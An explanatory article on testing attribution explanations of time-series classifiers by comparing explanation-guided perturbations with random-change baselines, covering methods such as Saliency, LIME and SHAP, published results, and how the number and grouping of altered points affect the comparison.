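# Random-Change Baselines for Testing Explanations of Time-Series Models

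## How explanations of time-series models are made and tested

An explanation of a time-series model marks certain moments in a recording as important to the model's output. To test the explanation, a tester alters those moments and measures how far the model's performance falls. As a control, the tester alters randomly chosen moments instead, and the performance that remains is the random-change baseline. This method is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to find out why trained models give the outputs they do. It is particularly useful for time series, where other ways of checking an explanation tend to work badly.

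A time series is a list of measurements in the order an instrument took them. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, electrodes on the skin record the heart's voltage many times a second, and each beat leaves a small bump (the P wave), a tall narrow spike (the QRS complex) and a broader bump (the T wave). *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel et al., 2019) writes a series as $t = (t_0, t_1, \dots, t_m)$, with one number per time point. A time-series classifier is a function that takes the whole series and returns a class, such as "normal beat" or "abnormal beat". It usually computes a score or probability for every class and returns the class with the highest. Many current classifiers are neural networks, which learn this function from labelled examples and store it in a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why a network chose a class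 by reading its weights.

An attribution is an explanation that scores each time point of an input by its importance to the model's output. Schlegel and colleagues write it as a list, $r = (r_0, r_1, \dots, r_m)$, of the same length as the series. Software typically draws it as a band of colour over the trace. For one abnormal heartbeat, the scores might be high on the QRS spike and close to zero on the flat stretch after the T wave. The scores apply only to that recording and that prediction.

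### Where the scores come from

One group of methods works backwards from the output through the network. The simplest is Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It scores each input value by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that value, which is roughly how much the output would change if the value changed slightly. This score is misleading where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so Saliency gives the input no importance, although only that input could have raised the output.

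Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal (an all-zero series, for example). It adds up the derivatives along the straight line from the reference to the real input $x$:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the reference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also uses a reference. It compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference and passes the differences back to the inputs. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP),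 which starts with the output score and divides it up. LRP splits each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Other methods need only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this local surrogate model are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP scores each input value by how much the expected output changes when that value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the values could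 be revealed one at a time. A long series has too many orders to compute, so practical versions sample them. Grouping neighbouring time points into segments reduces the computation further, according to *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026).

Occlusion is the crudest method. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). The method also works on time series. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that blanks out a stretch of the series and measures that stretch's importance by the change in the predicted class's probability.

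These methods can disagree even when none of them contains a mistake. For example, suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and both reference values at 0. Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole output, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. With a real network and a thousand time points, a user may get several quite different bands of colour for the same heartbeat, and needs a way to check whether any of them describes the model.

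### Why attributions are hard to check

An attribution could be checked against a record of the points the model used, but such a record (a "ground truth") almost never exists for real data. Sometimes there is instead a record of the features that determine the correct label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes these from the features that drive the model's prediction, and only the latter can show whether an attribution is right about the model.

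Heartbeats make the difference easy to see. The evaluation in *GRAIL* (2026) includes ECG data on which cardiologists have marked the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and in *TimeSAE* (2026) the QRS interval serves as the ground truth for detecting arrhythmias. These are sensible stand-ins. But a classifier could have learned to go by the shape of the T wave, or by electrical hum from one hospital's machine, and an attribution that correctly scored those points highest would then do badly against the cardiologists' marks. (Two other datasets in *GRAIL*, both from industrial sensors, have no marks at all.)

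Bach and colleagues found the same thing with handwritten digits. Their method gave high scores to some blank pixels, which would count as errors if the scores were checked against an outline of the digit. But when they flipped those pixels, the network's score for the correct digit fell quickly. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, since the two digits differ largely in the empty space on the left of the 3.

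Researchers can work around the missing record by building artificial data with a known pattern planted in it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this for time series, images and tables, and found significant limitations in the nine attribution methods they tested. However, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that high accuracy on such data does not guarantee that the model relies on the planted pattern. Even if a method does well on artificial data, it may not give a correct attribution for a particular hospital's classifier.

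The remaining option is to look at the attribution and judge whether it makes sense. This at least seems possible with photographs, where a person can check that the colour lies on the dog when the model's output is "dog". Rojat and colleagues argue that people understand a photograph at once but are not used to doing so with a signal drawn as a line, and Schlegel and colleagues consider raw time series hard to interpret even for domain experts.

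Baer and colleagues chose time series for a user study for this reason. Their 200 participants saw artificial traces with highlighted regions and had to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The highlight overlapped the region that decided the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some people scored well above chance. The study measured how well people understood the AI rather than whether they could spot a bad explanation, but it gives little reason to trust inspection by eye.

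Even when a viewer notices something odd, such as colour on the flat line between two beats, the attribution may be an inaccurate account of a good model or an accurate account of a bad one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a person cannot confidently tell which. The review collects automatic alternatives to human judgement from 362 publications and sorts them into 41 groups of metrics.

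### The change test

One widely used alternative does without a ground truth. If the model's output really depended on the points with the highest scores, then spoiling those points should damage the model's performance. For a set of ECG recordings with known labels, the test goes like this:

1. Compute the attribution for each recording and rank its time points from the highest score to the lowest.
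2. Overwrite the top-ranked points, say the top tenth, with a replacement value such as zero (a choice that affects the result). This is the explanation-guided change.
3. Run the same trained model on the altered recordings.
4. Compare a quality metric (qm), such as accuracy, before and after.

If the classifier labelled 95% of the beats correctly before the change and 60% after it, the fall is 35 percentage points. Step 3 uses the *same* model for a reason. A retrained model could learn to get by on the points that remain, and its accuracy would then reveal how much those points are worth to a new model, when the attribution was about the old one. (Some researchers do retrain, as a separate kind of test.)

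The property being tested is usually called faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it as whether an attribution reflects what the model does, rather than what a human would do with the same input. The paper lists the fall after removing the top features as one of several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent.

The test came from work on images. Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of handwritten digits, black to white and white to black, in the order of their LRP scores. The network's score for the correct digit dropped fast when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and only slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. Later the same year, an overlapping team extended the procedure to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015). They ranked squares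 of nine by nine pixels by importance, then filled them with random values one at a time, starting with the most important, and ran the network after each change. They filled 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random values.

Altering more and more of the input in this way produces a curve, with the amount altered along the bottom and the model's score up the side. A good attribution should make the curve drop *early*. Samek and colleagues condense it into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

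$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the score for the class, $x^{(0)}$ is the untouched input, $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ alterations, $L$ is the number of alterations, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the images. Suppose one attribution takes the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three steps, and another takes it from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Both end at 0.2, so comparing the scores only after the third step would not distinguish them. Their AOPCs are 0.425 and 0.275, because the first attribution ranked the damaging points earlier.

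Schlegel and colleagues applied the test to time series in 2019, using ten datasets, including the MIT-BIH collection of heartbeats. They returned to changing the series in a single step, replacing every point whose score exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, with either zero or the maximum minus its value. They also measured accuracy instead of the class score, which Samek and colleagues had used. Accuracy is what most users of a classifier care about, but it is a coarser measure because it changes only when a prediction switches between right and wrong, while a class score can fall a long way before that happens.

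The test is still used with little change. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), the classifier cuts each series into patches and describes each patch by its assignment to a set of learned concepts. The test ranks the patches once, replaces their assignments one after another from the top rank down until all are replaced, and tracks the frozen classifier's accuracy. The summary score is the area under the accuracy curve, for which lower is better, whereas higher is better for AOPC.

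It remains unclear how to interpret the size of a fall in performance after masking. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) reports that masking the points its attribution scored highest cut the model's AUROC by 63.53% on the Epilepsy dataset. Masking the points chosen by rival methods caused smaller falls, and the paper treats a larger fall as a sign of higher fidelity. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Even if the model started at 1, a fall of that size would leave it with at most 0.36. Losing all useful information would only bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, so either the signal left in the unmasked points or the masking itself must have pushed it lower.

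Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 about the second possibility, that the score may drop simply because the altered picture is unlike anything in the network's training data. An ECG with a tenth of its points set to zero has notches and jumps that no heart produces, and these might cause a classifier to make errors wherever they occur. Some, perhaps most, of the 35 points of lost accuracy in the example above could have come from this alone. The test therefore needs a way to decide how large a drop must be to count in the attribution's favour.

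## The random-change baseline and the ordering it should produce

A tester can judge the size of a drop in performance by making the same changes to the same recordings at random places and measuring the drop that results. Samek and colleagues did this with photographs in 2015. They tested three attribution methods and a random ordering of the squares, then plotted each method's AOPC relative to that of the random ordering. Schlegel and colleagues applied this control to time series in 2019 and stated the expected result as an ordering of three measurements.

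### The procedure and the ordering

Their test begins with the explanation-guided change already described, applied to the time points whose scores lie above the 90th percentile. The control then takes three more steps:

1. Go back to the unaltered series and give every point a random score.
2. Select the same number of points as before, this time by their random scores.
3. Alter those points in the same way, run the same model and record the quality metric once more.

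The last step yields the random-change baseline. If the attribution has found points that matter to the model, the three results should line up like this:

$$\text{qm}(\text{original}) \;\ge\; \text{qm}(\text{random change}) \;>\; \text{qm}(\text{explanation-guided change})$$

Suppose a classifier of series with 100 time points has an accuracy of 0.94 on unaltered data, and ten points in each series lie above the 90th percentile of the attribution's scores. Setting ten random points to zero lowers the accuracy to 0.88, and setting the ten top-scored points to zero lowers it to 0.60. The ordering holds, since 0.94 ≥ 0.88 > 0.60. The explanation-guided change alone would show a fall of 0.34, but 0.06 of that also occurs when the points are chosen at random. The remaining 0.28 depends on which points the attribution scored highest.

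The 0.06 reflects more than the side effect of writing zeros into a series. Ten random points out of 100 include, on average, one of the ten top-scored points, so the random change may zero some points the model needs. It therefore doesn't show what happens when a tester alters only points known to be useless.

The inequality 0.94 ≥ 0.88 depends on the model and the alteration, not on the attribution. Altering points at random should not improve a model's accuracy, but it may well leave it unchanged, so the inequality allows a tie. For example, if a classifier depends on only five of the 100 points, ten random points will miss all five in about 58% of the series. If accuracy rises after a random change, this suggests that the replacement values are helping the model or that the test set is too small to give a stable estimate.

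Changing the ten points the attribution scored highest lowered the model's accuracy to 0.60, while changing ten random points left it at 0.88. The attribution's claim rests on the strict inequality 0.88 > 0.60, which is easy to satisfy by luck. If the scores had nothing to do with the model, the top ten points would be just another random ten, so the null reference is an explanation-guided accuracy about equal to the random one. In a single comparison, luck alone would put it lower about half the time. A gap of 0.28 is much better evidence than a gap of 0.01, but how much better depends on how much the accuracy varies from one random change to another, which a p-value takes into account.

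These inequality signs apply to a metric for which higher is better. For an error measure, such as the root mean squared error of a forecast, they reverse. Papers sometimes print them the wrong way round. The 2019 paper misprints the ordering once and gives it correctly later. Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, describe a fall in accuracy but print the inequality for an error measure.

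Forecasting models don't predict classes, so testers can't count correct classifications and have to adapt the comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masks positions from most to least important, tracks how far the forecast moves, and compares the resulting curve with one from masking in random order. Across 30 series drawn at random from a panel of 174,685, masking in attribution order moved the forecast far faster. The gap between the two curves had a standard deviation across series about as large as its mean. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, random order would move the forecast faster in about one series in six. The ordering can therefore hold on average but fail for an individual series.

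### The 2019 results

Schlegel and colleagues tested five attribution methods (Saliency, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP) on ten datasets and three types of model. The first was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small learned filters along the series. The second was a recurrent network (RNN), which processes time points in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. The third was based on ResNet, a deeper convolutional design with shortcut connections that skip layers.

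They altered the series in four ways. Two are the single-point replacements already described, which change the value to zero or to the maximum minus the value ("inverse"). The other two change a short interval around each selected point, because a model may depend on the shape of an interval rather than on single values. "Swap" reorders the values in the interval, and "mean" sets them all to their average.

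The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over datasets. A higher score is better for an attribution, and the score for random points is the one to beat. These are the comparisons that matter most:

| Model | Kind of change | Attribution | Fall in accuracy | Fall after random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-based | all four | SHAP | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| ResNet-based | all four | LIME | smaller than random each time | 0.04 to 0.21 |
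| CNN | inverse | SHAP | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| CNN | inverse | Saliency, DeepLIFT | 0.45 | 0.45 |

SHAP on the ResNet-based models is the clearest success. Its smallest fall, 0.29, is larger than the largest random fall, 0.21, so the ordering holds for every kind of change.

On the same models, LIME does worse than the random change, a failure that only this comparison could expose. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, give a simple way for a method with access to the model to do worse than chance. Random points hit some useful parts of a series by accident, while an attribution that keeps picking the flat stretch after the T wave hits none. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, raise another possibility, that the method may have the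 order of importance backwards. In that case its scores contain usable information, and a tester could reverse them.

Their own experiments bear on this, though with a different measure. They scored twelve methods on a ResNet trained on FordA, a two-class set of engine-sensor recordings, using an index from 0 to 1 for how far and how consistently a method separates relevant from irrelevant points. With the best-performing replacement value, the top method reached 0.4507, while randomly generated scores got 0.0093, KernelSHAP 0.0047 and LIME 0.0000. The index ignores the direction of the ranking, so a method that consistently ranked points backwards would have scored high. LIME's scores on this model look more like noise than a reversed ranking. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, so SHAP's 2019 result on the ResNet-based models evidently does not carry over to every implementation and every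 model.

The CNN results show best why the control is worth running. Inverting the points that Saliency scored highest produced a fall of 0.45, but inverting random points produced the same fall, so the result does not support Saliency. The inversion itself is probably responsible. In a series with a mean of zero and a maximum of 3, it turns a typical value of 0 into a 3. This fills the altered series with spikes at the top of its range, and a CNN's filters respond to spikes wherever they are. The result does not show that Saliency or DeepLIFT chose the wrong points, because inversion could not distinguish good points from bad ones on this model. For the same reason, SHAP's fall of 0.46 does not show that it chose the right ones.

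DeepLIFT on the RNN scored 0.00 under all four kinds of change, so altering the points it ranked highest made no measurable difference to accuracy. This result alone doesn't show whether DeepLIFT picked points that this RNN hardly used or something went wrong in computing DeepLIFT's scores for a recurrent network.

The paper reports no repeated random draws and no error bars, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.45 is uninterpretable. Even for the wide gaps on the ResNet-based models, readers can't tell how much the random figure would change if the points were drawn again. Nguyen and colleagues object that the paper gives only the average over datasets, even though a change in accuracy does not mean the same thing on different datasets. A model with an accuracy of 0.95 can lose 0.45 before it is reduced to guessing if there are two equally common classes, and 0.85 if there are ten. A few datasets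 with many classes could therefore dominate the average, and SHAP could have done worse than random points on some of the others without the table showing it.

The team called these results preliminary. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, 2020) presents a plan to retest whether SHAP was the best method, using 15 attribution methods, seven kinds of change and three random baselines instead of one.

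### Studies that leave the control out

Later work in this line stopped using the random change. In 2023, Schlegel and Keim compared seven attribution methods under 16 kinds of change, but none of their tests altered randomly chosen points. "Random" in their results refers to random values written into the points that the attribution chose.

They altered more and more of each series, starting with the top-scored points, and counted how many predictions had changed by the time they stopped. On FordA's 3,601 training series, six of the seven methods changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions, and they did so under all nine of the changes that act on single points. Seldom do different methods agree so well. The total is a little under half of the series in a two-class dataset, which is what one would expect if the altered series all drifted into the same class, whichever points went first.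 A run with randomly chosen points would have tested this directly. If it had also changed about 1,743 predictions, the counts would carry no information about the attributions. (Altering whole stretches did separate the methods more.)

The omission matters because Schlegel and Keim recommend Saliency when time is short, on the grounds that it is quick and often changed many predictions. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested plain gradients, which Saliency uses, on FordA and three other datasets, and judged the resulting rankings often no better than random ordering. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they used different networks and measures, and the earlier one examined training data that its networks had overfitted. But without a random-change baseline, we can't tell whether Saliency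 passed the easiest test in the 2023 study, which is to do better than random changes.

Heartbeat models raise the same difficulty. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to ECG classifiers whose AUROC exceeded 0.95. They replaced the highest-scored 1% of each recording, then the next 1%, up to 30%, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus a little noise. The AUROC fell furthest, to about 0.50, with SmoothGrad, which averages Saliency over noisy copies of the input. It fell to 0.65 with three methods and to about 0.75 with most of the others. With GradCAM, which derives its scores from the activity of a network's convolutional layers, it fell only to 0.92.

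Whether an AUROC of 0.75 is a good result depends on the effect of replacing a random 30% of the points. If that leaves the AUROC at 0.93, nearly every method found points that matter to the model, but if it leaves the AUROC at 0.75, most methods did no better than chance. The main text describes no random change, so readers can compare the 12 methods with each other but can't tell whether a given one beats chance. GradCAM's 0.92 is a partial substitute because it shows that replacing 30% of a recording can have little effect on the AUROC, though it doesn't show the effect when the replaced points are scattered at random.

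A ranking of explanation methods always puts one first, even if none of them is any good. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) included a random explanation when comparing methods on two real datasets. SHAP ranked first on both, but it was close to the random explanation on one and far ahead of it on the other. Ranks alone would not have shown this difference. The more recent *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* also includes a random control, comparing its own ranking of patches with a random ranking and a reversed one.

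### What the comparison takes for granted

In the 2020 plan, Schlegel and colleagues write that the ordering holds if the attribution captures relevant information that the model has learned. A tester reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that the attribution is good if the ordering appears and bad if there is a tie. Both inferences need assumptions about the model, the alteration, the random points and the metric.

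The test assumes that the model depends on some time points more than others. If the evidence is spread evenly along the series, changing any ten points lowers accuracy about as much as changing any other ten, and even a perfect attribution does no better than a random choice of points. Samek and colleagues saw something close to this with photographs. The gap between the attribution methods and the random ordering was much smaller on two collections of scenes than on a collection of pictures with clearer objects, and they explained this by noting that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. A heartbeat classifier that relied on electrical hum present throughout the recording would behave similarly. A model that ignores its input and always gives the same output violates the assumption completely, because its accuracy is the same in all three measurements, whatever the attribution.

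The alteration is supposed to remove information and add none. In the 2019 test on the CNN, inversion probably broke this assumption by adding spikes. A replacement value that adds no spikes can break it too. Baer and colleagues point out that a classifier may have learned to associate a value such as zero with a particular class. Replacing the important points of a series in that class with zeros could then strengthen the prediction, making a correct attribution appear to fail. Comparing the result with a random change does not reliably cancel this effect, because a zero may count as evidence at one place in the series and mean nothing at another. A badly chosen replacement value can therefore make an attribution look worse or better than it is.

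Changing equal numbers of random and high-scoring points does not guarantee equal disruption, because high scores tend to cluster and random points scatter. If the "mean" change uses an interval that reaches one point to either side, ten adjacent points lead to 12 altered values, while ten well-separated points lead to 30. This makes the random change unfairly hard to beat. The "zero" change alters the same number of values in both cases, but ten adjacent zeros create one flat stretch with a jump at each end, while ten isolated zeros create up to 20 jumps. The random change is then harder to beat if the model is sensitive to jumps, and easier to beat if it is sensitive to long flat stretches. The result of a single random draw also depends on luck, since it may hit or miss the QRS spike.

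Finally, the metric has to register the loss. Accuracy is coarse, and it can also hide damage when classes are unequal. Suppose 90% of the beats in a test set are normal and the alteration makes the model label every beat "normal". Accuracy would fall by only 0.04, from 0.94 to 0.90, even though the model no longer detected any abnormal beats. Accuracy can also start too low to fall much further. If the random change in the invented example had reduced accuracy to 0.52 on two equally common classes, the model would already have been close to guessing, and even the best attribution could have done little more damage.

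## Choosing how many and which time points to change at random

A random change is a fair baseline if it resembles the change that an attribution unrelated to the model would cause. It must therefore alter as many points in each series as the explanation-guided change does, and it should group them similarly in time. The 2019 test by Schlegel and colleagues alters the same number of points but scatters them, which can change whether an attribution passes.

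### Matching the number of points

Changing more points generally lowers accuracy more, wherever the points lie. Suppose one attribution marks 3 points per series, and changing them lowers accuracy by 0.05, while changing 3 random points lowers it by 0.01. A second attribution marks 60 points, and changing them lowers accuracy by 0.40, while changing 60 random points lowers it by 0.38. The second attribution produces the larger drop, but nearly all of that drop comes from the number of points changed.

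The random change has to alter the same number of points as the explanation-guided change in each series, because matching only the average can mislead. Suppose an attribution marks 2 points in half of the series and 38 in the other half, and the model gets any series wrong once 30 of its points are set to zero, whichever they are. Zeroing the marked points makes half of the predictions wrong, while zeroing 20 random points in every series, the same average number, makes none wrong. The attribution then seems informative, even though only the number of zeroed points matters.

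In their 2020 plan for a larger study, Schlegel and colleagues set out three rules for selecting the points to alter. They normalise the scores within each series and then select one of the following:

- the 5% of points with the highest scores
- every point whose score exceeds $\max - 0.1\,(\max - \text{mean})$, computed from that series' scores
- every point whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.8

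The top-5% rule selects 25 points in every series of 500. The number of points that pass either threshold varies with the distribution of attribution scores, from possibly just one when a single score is far higher than the rest to many when a long stretch of scores is similarly high.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the threshold computed from the maximum and the mean falls well above the 95th percentile for most series. The plan puts it at the 95th percentile, which is about right for a series of 20 points. In a series of 500 points, the largest score is about three standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and typically only two or three points exceed it. Changing so few points may not flip any predictions, in which case accuracy cannot separate a good attribution from a random one.

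For each rule, the plan calls for four altered copies of the test set. One has changes at the points the rule selected. The other three have changes at random points, one with the same number of points as the rule selected, one with ten percent more and one with ten percent fewer. With three rules, that makes 12 altered test sets for each kind of change, or 84 for the plan's seven kinds.

Comparing unequal numbers of random changes shows how much the baseline depends on the count. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.885 after 22 random changes, 0.880 after 25 and 0.875 after 28. If changing the 25 top-scored points lowers accuracy to 0.60, a small counting error could not explain the gap. If accuracy only falls to 0.877, the attribution beats changing 25 random points but loses to changing 28. The check only works on long series. Each series in the ElectricDevices dataset has 96 points, so 5%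 is about five points, and 10% more or fewer is a difference of only half a point. All three counts may then round to the same number.

There is also a limit to how many points a tester can usefully alter. In their 2023 comparison of 16 kinds of change, Schlegel and Keim lowered the threshold step by step from the 99th percentile to the 25th, by which point they were altering three quarters of a series. A random three quarters would have included, on average, three quarters of the top-scored points. Two changes that overlap this much will affect predictions similarly even if the attribution is excellent. On the FordB dataset, many predictions flipped only after much of the series had been altered, when a random comparison would have been least informative.

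When changes spread to neighbouring points, the random baseline should match the number of values altered rather than the number of points chosen. Schlegel and Keim's interval changes each cover a tenth of the series, or 50 values on FordA, so changing ten adjacent marked points alters 59 values, while changing ten random points alters roughly 300.

### The planned study

The larger study seems never to have been published. Schlegel and colleagues presented their plan for it in 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop was for pre-registered papers, which reviewers judge on the experimental protocol before any results exist (NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*). The study is not among the 23 papers in the proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, nor is it in the list of Schlegel's publications up to 2025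 kept by DBVIS, a research group at the University of Konstanz. It is therefore unknown whether SHAP would still have come out best against three random-change baselines.

Like the comparison of 16 kinds of change, the follow-up *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) includes no random change, but its score penalizes attributions more the further the altered series is from the original. In one FordA example, the change based on Saliency barely altered the series, while the changes based on four other methods altered it heavily. However, this penalty does not show whether an equally large change elsewhere in the series would also have flipped the prediction.

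### Why grouping matters

High scores cluster because the evidence in a time series is usually a shape, such as the QRS spike, that spans many points. Some methods also guarantee runs of equal scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments so that SHAP computes only one value per segment. The paper's tests rank single points, so every point in a segment was given either the segment's value or that value divided by the segment's length. Dividing can change which segment ranks first. A 40-point segment with a value of 0.4 outranks a 10-point segment with a value of 0.2 if each point receives the full value. After division, points in the longer segment score 0.01 and points in the shorter one score 0.02, so the shorter segment ranks first. Division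 improved the test results in the vast majority of cases.

Tied scores can also change how many points are altered. The 2019 rule alters a point only if its score is larger than the 90th percentile. If the top-scoring segment covers 20 of 100 points, all 20 share the highest score, which is also the 90th percentile, so the rule alters none of them.

A small example shows how much grouping can matter. Suppose a model depends on a 10-point feature in the middle of a 100-point series, and a random change alters ten points. Ten scattered points hit 1.0 feature points on average, and a random block of ten neighbouring points hits 1.1. The block's average is slightly higher because blocks have to fit inside the series, so they cover its middle more often than its ends. The averages are close, but the chances of a large overlap are not:

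| Feature points hit | Ten scattered points | One 10-point block |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| at least 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| at least 3 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| at least 5 | 0.0007 | 0.12 |

The block column comes from counting. A block can start in 91 places, and 11 of them give an overlap of five or more, so the probability is 11/91, or 0.12. For scattered points, the probability of hitting exactly $k$ feature points is

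$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{90}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

and adding this up from $k = 5$ to $k = 10$ gives about 0.0007.

Suppose the model correctly classifies 1,000 unaltered series but misclassifies a series once at least five of its ten feature points are altered. If an attribution marks a block at a random place in each series, with no connection to the model, altering those blocks would make the model misclassify about 120 series. Altering ten randomly scattered points per series would make it misclassify about one. This worthless attribution would therefore look clearly successful against a baseline of scattered points, and a larger test set would only make it look more convincing. It would show no advantage over a baseline of random blocks.

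Scattered random points can also make the control too strong. If losing a single feature point causes a mistake, scattered points cause one in 67% of the series and random blocks in only 21%. An attribution that marks runs could then fail against scattered points even if it carries some real information. Whether the control is too strong or too weak depends on how many feature points the model can lose before it makes a mistake, which the tester usually doesn't know in advance.

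This weakens some of the results described earlier. In the 2019 study, SHAP clearly beat random changes on the ResNet-based models, but the random points were scattered, so part of its lead may come from grouping. With the "mean" change on the recurrent network, Saliency produced a fall of 0.22 and the random change 0.03. The number of altered values is unlikely to explain this gap, because scattered intervals overlap less and so the random change probably altered more values. Grouping could still have helped Saliency, since its altered values were more concentrated.

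*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* has a similar weakness. Its control masks positions in a random order within a 90-day window, so at first it removes isolated days. Masking by an attribution that favoured recent sales would remove an unbroken run, and losing a whole week may well worsen the forecast more than losing seven days spread over three months. The paper also runs the test in reverse, starting from an input made entirely of replacement values and restoring the true ones in order of importance. An unbroken run of restored days gives the forecaster a recognisable piece of the series, which scattered days do not.

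Changing the input in fixed units avoids part of the problem. Samek and colleagues changed squares, so their attribution-guided and random changes had the same fine structure. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* does the same for time series by changing patches. An attribution may still favour several adjacent units, and neither random control matches that clustering.

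### Random changes that keep the grouping

A tester who wants to keep more of the attribution's structure has several options, which differ in what they hold fixed:

| Points to alter | Kept from the attribution | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random points | number | grouping, position |
| Random blocks | number, lengths of the runs | gaps between runs, position |
| Shuffled attribution scores | number, the set of score values | grouping, position |
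| Attribution shifted along the time axis | number, lengths of the runs, gaps | position |
| Attribution of another series | typical grouping and position | the link to this series |

If the test depends only on which points score highest, shuffling the scores is the same as drawing points at random, even though shuffling uses the attribution's own values. After a shuffle, the top ten scores are equally likely to land on any ten points.

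A free shuffle may be unsuitable for attribution scores because neighbouring scores can resemble each other even when they reveal nothing about the model. A permutation test compares a result with the results from reordered data, and it is exact if the data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, which means that every reordering is equally probable. Attribution scores probably do not meet this condition. Roach and Valdar (2018), in *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*, warn that the test's intuitive appeal has led people to use it where other methods may fit better. They propose weighting each reordering by its probability under the null hypothesis. For an attribution, this would require a probability for every possible arrangement of scores, which nobody has. It is more practical to use only rearrangements that an unrelated attribution could plausibly have produced.

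Random blocks are the simplest of these. If an attribution marks runs of six, three and one points, the tester places runs of the same lengths at random without letting them touch. The blocks cover the ends of the series less often than the middle, which matters if the feature is at an end. In the example above, a random block would change an average of only 0.6 points of a feature in the first ten points, compared with 1.1 if the feature were in the middle.

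A cyclic shift avoids this by sliding the whole attribution along the time axis and moving whatever runs off one end to the other. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) used such shifts in *AGRI-Fidelity* to test whether models that detect poultry disease from sound agree on which sounds matter. They trained four classifiers on spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency at each moment, and reduced each classifier's attribution to a mask of its highest-scored cells. They counted the cells the masks had in common, then shifted each mask by its own random amount and counted again. Shifting keeps the pattern within each mask but destroys the alignment between masks, so the average count after shifting, divided by the original count, estimates how much of the agreement is due to chance.

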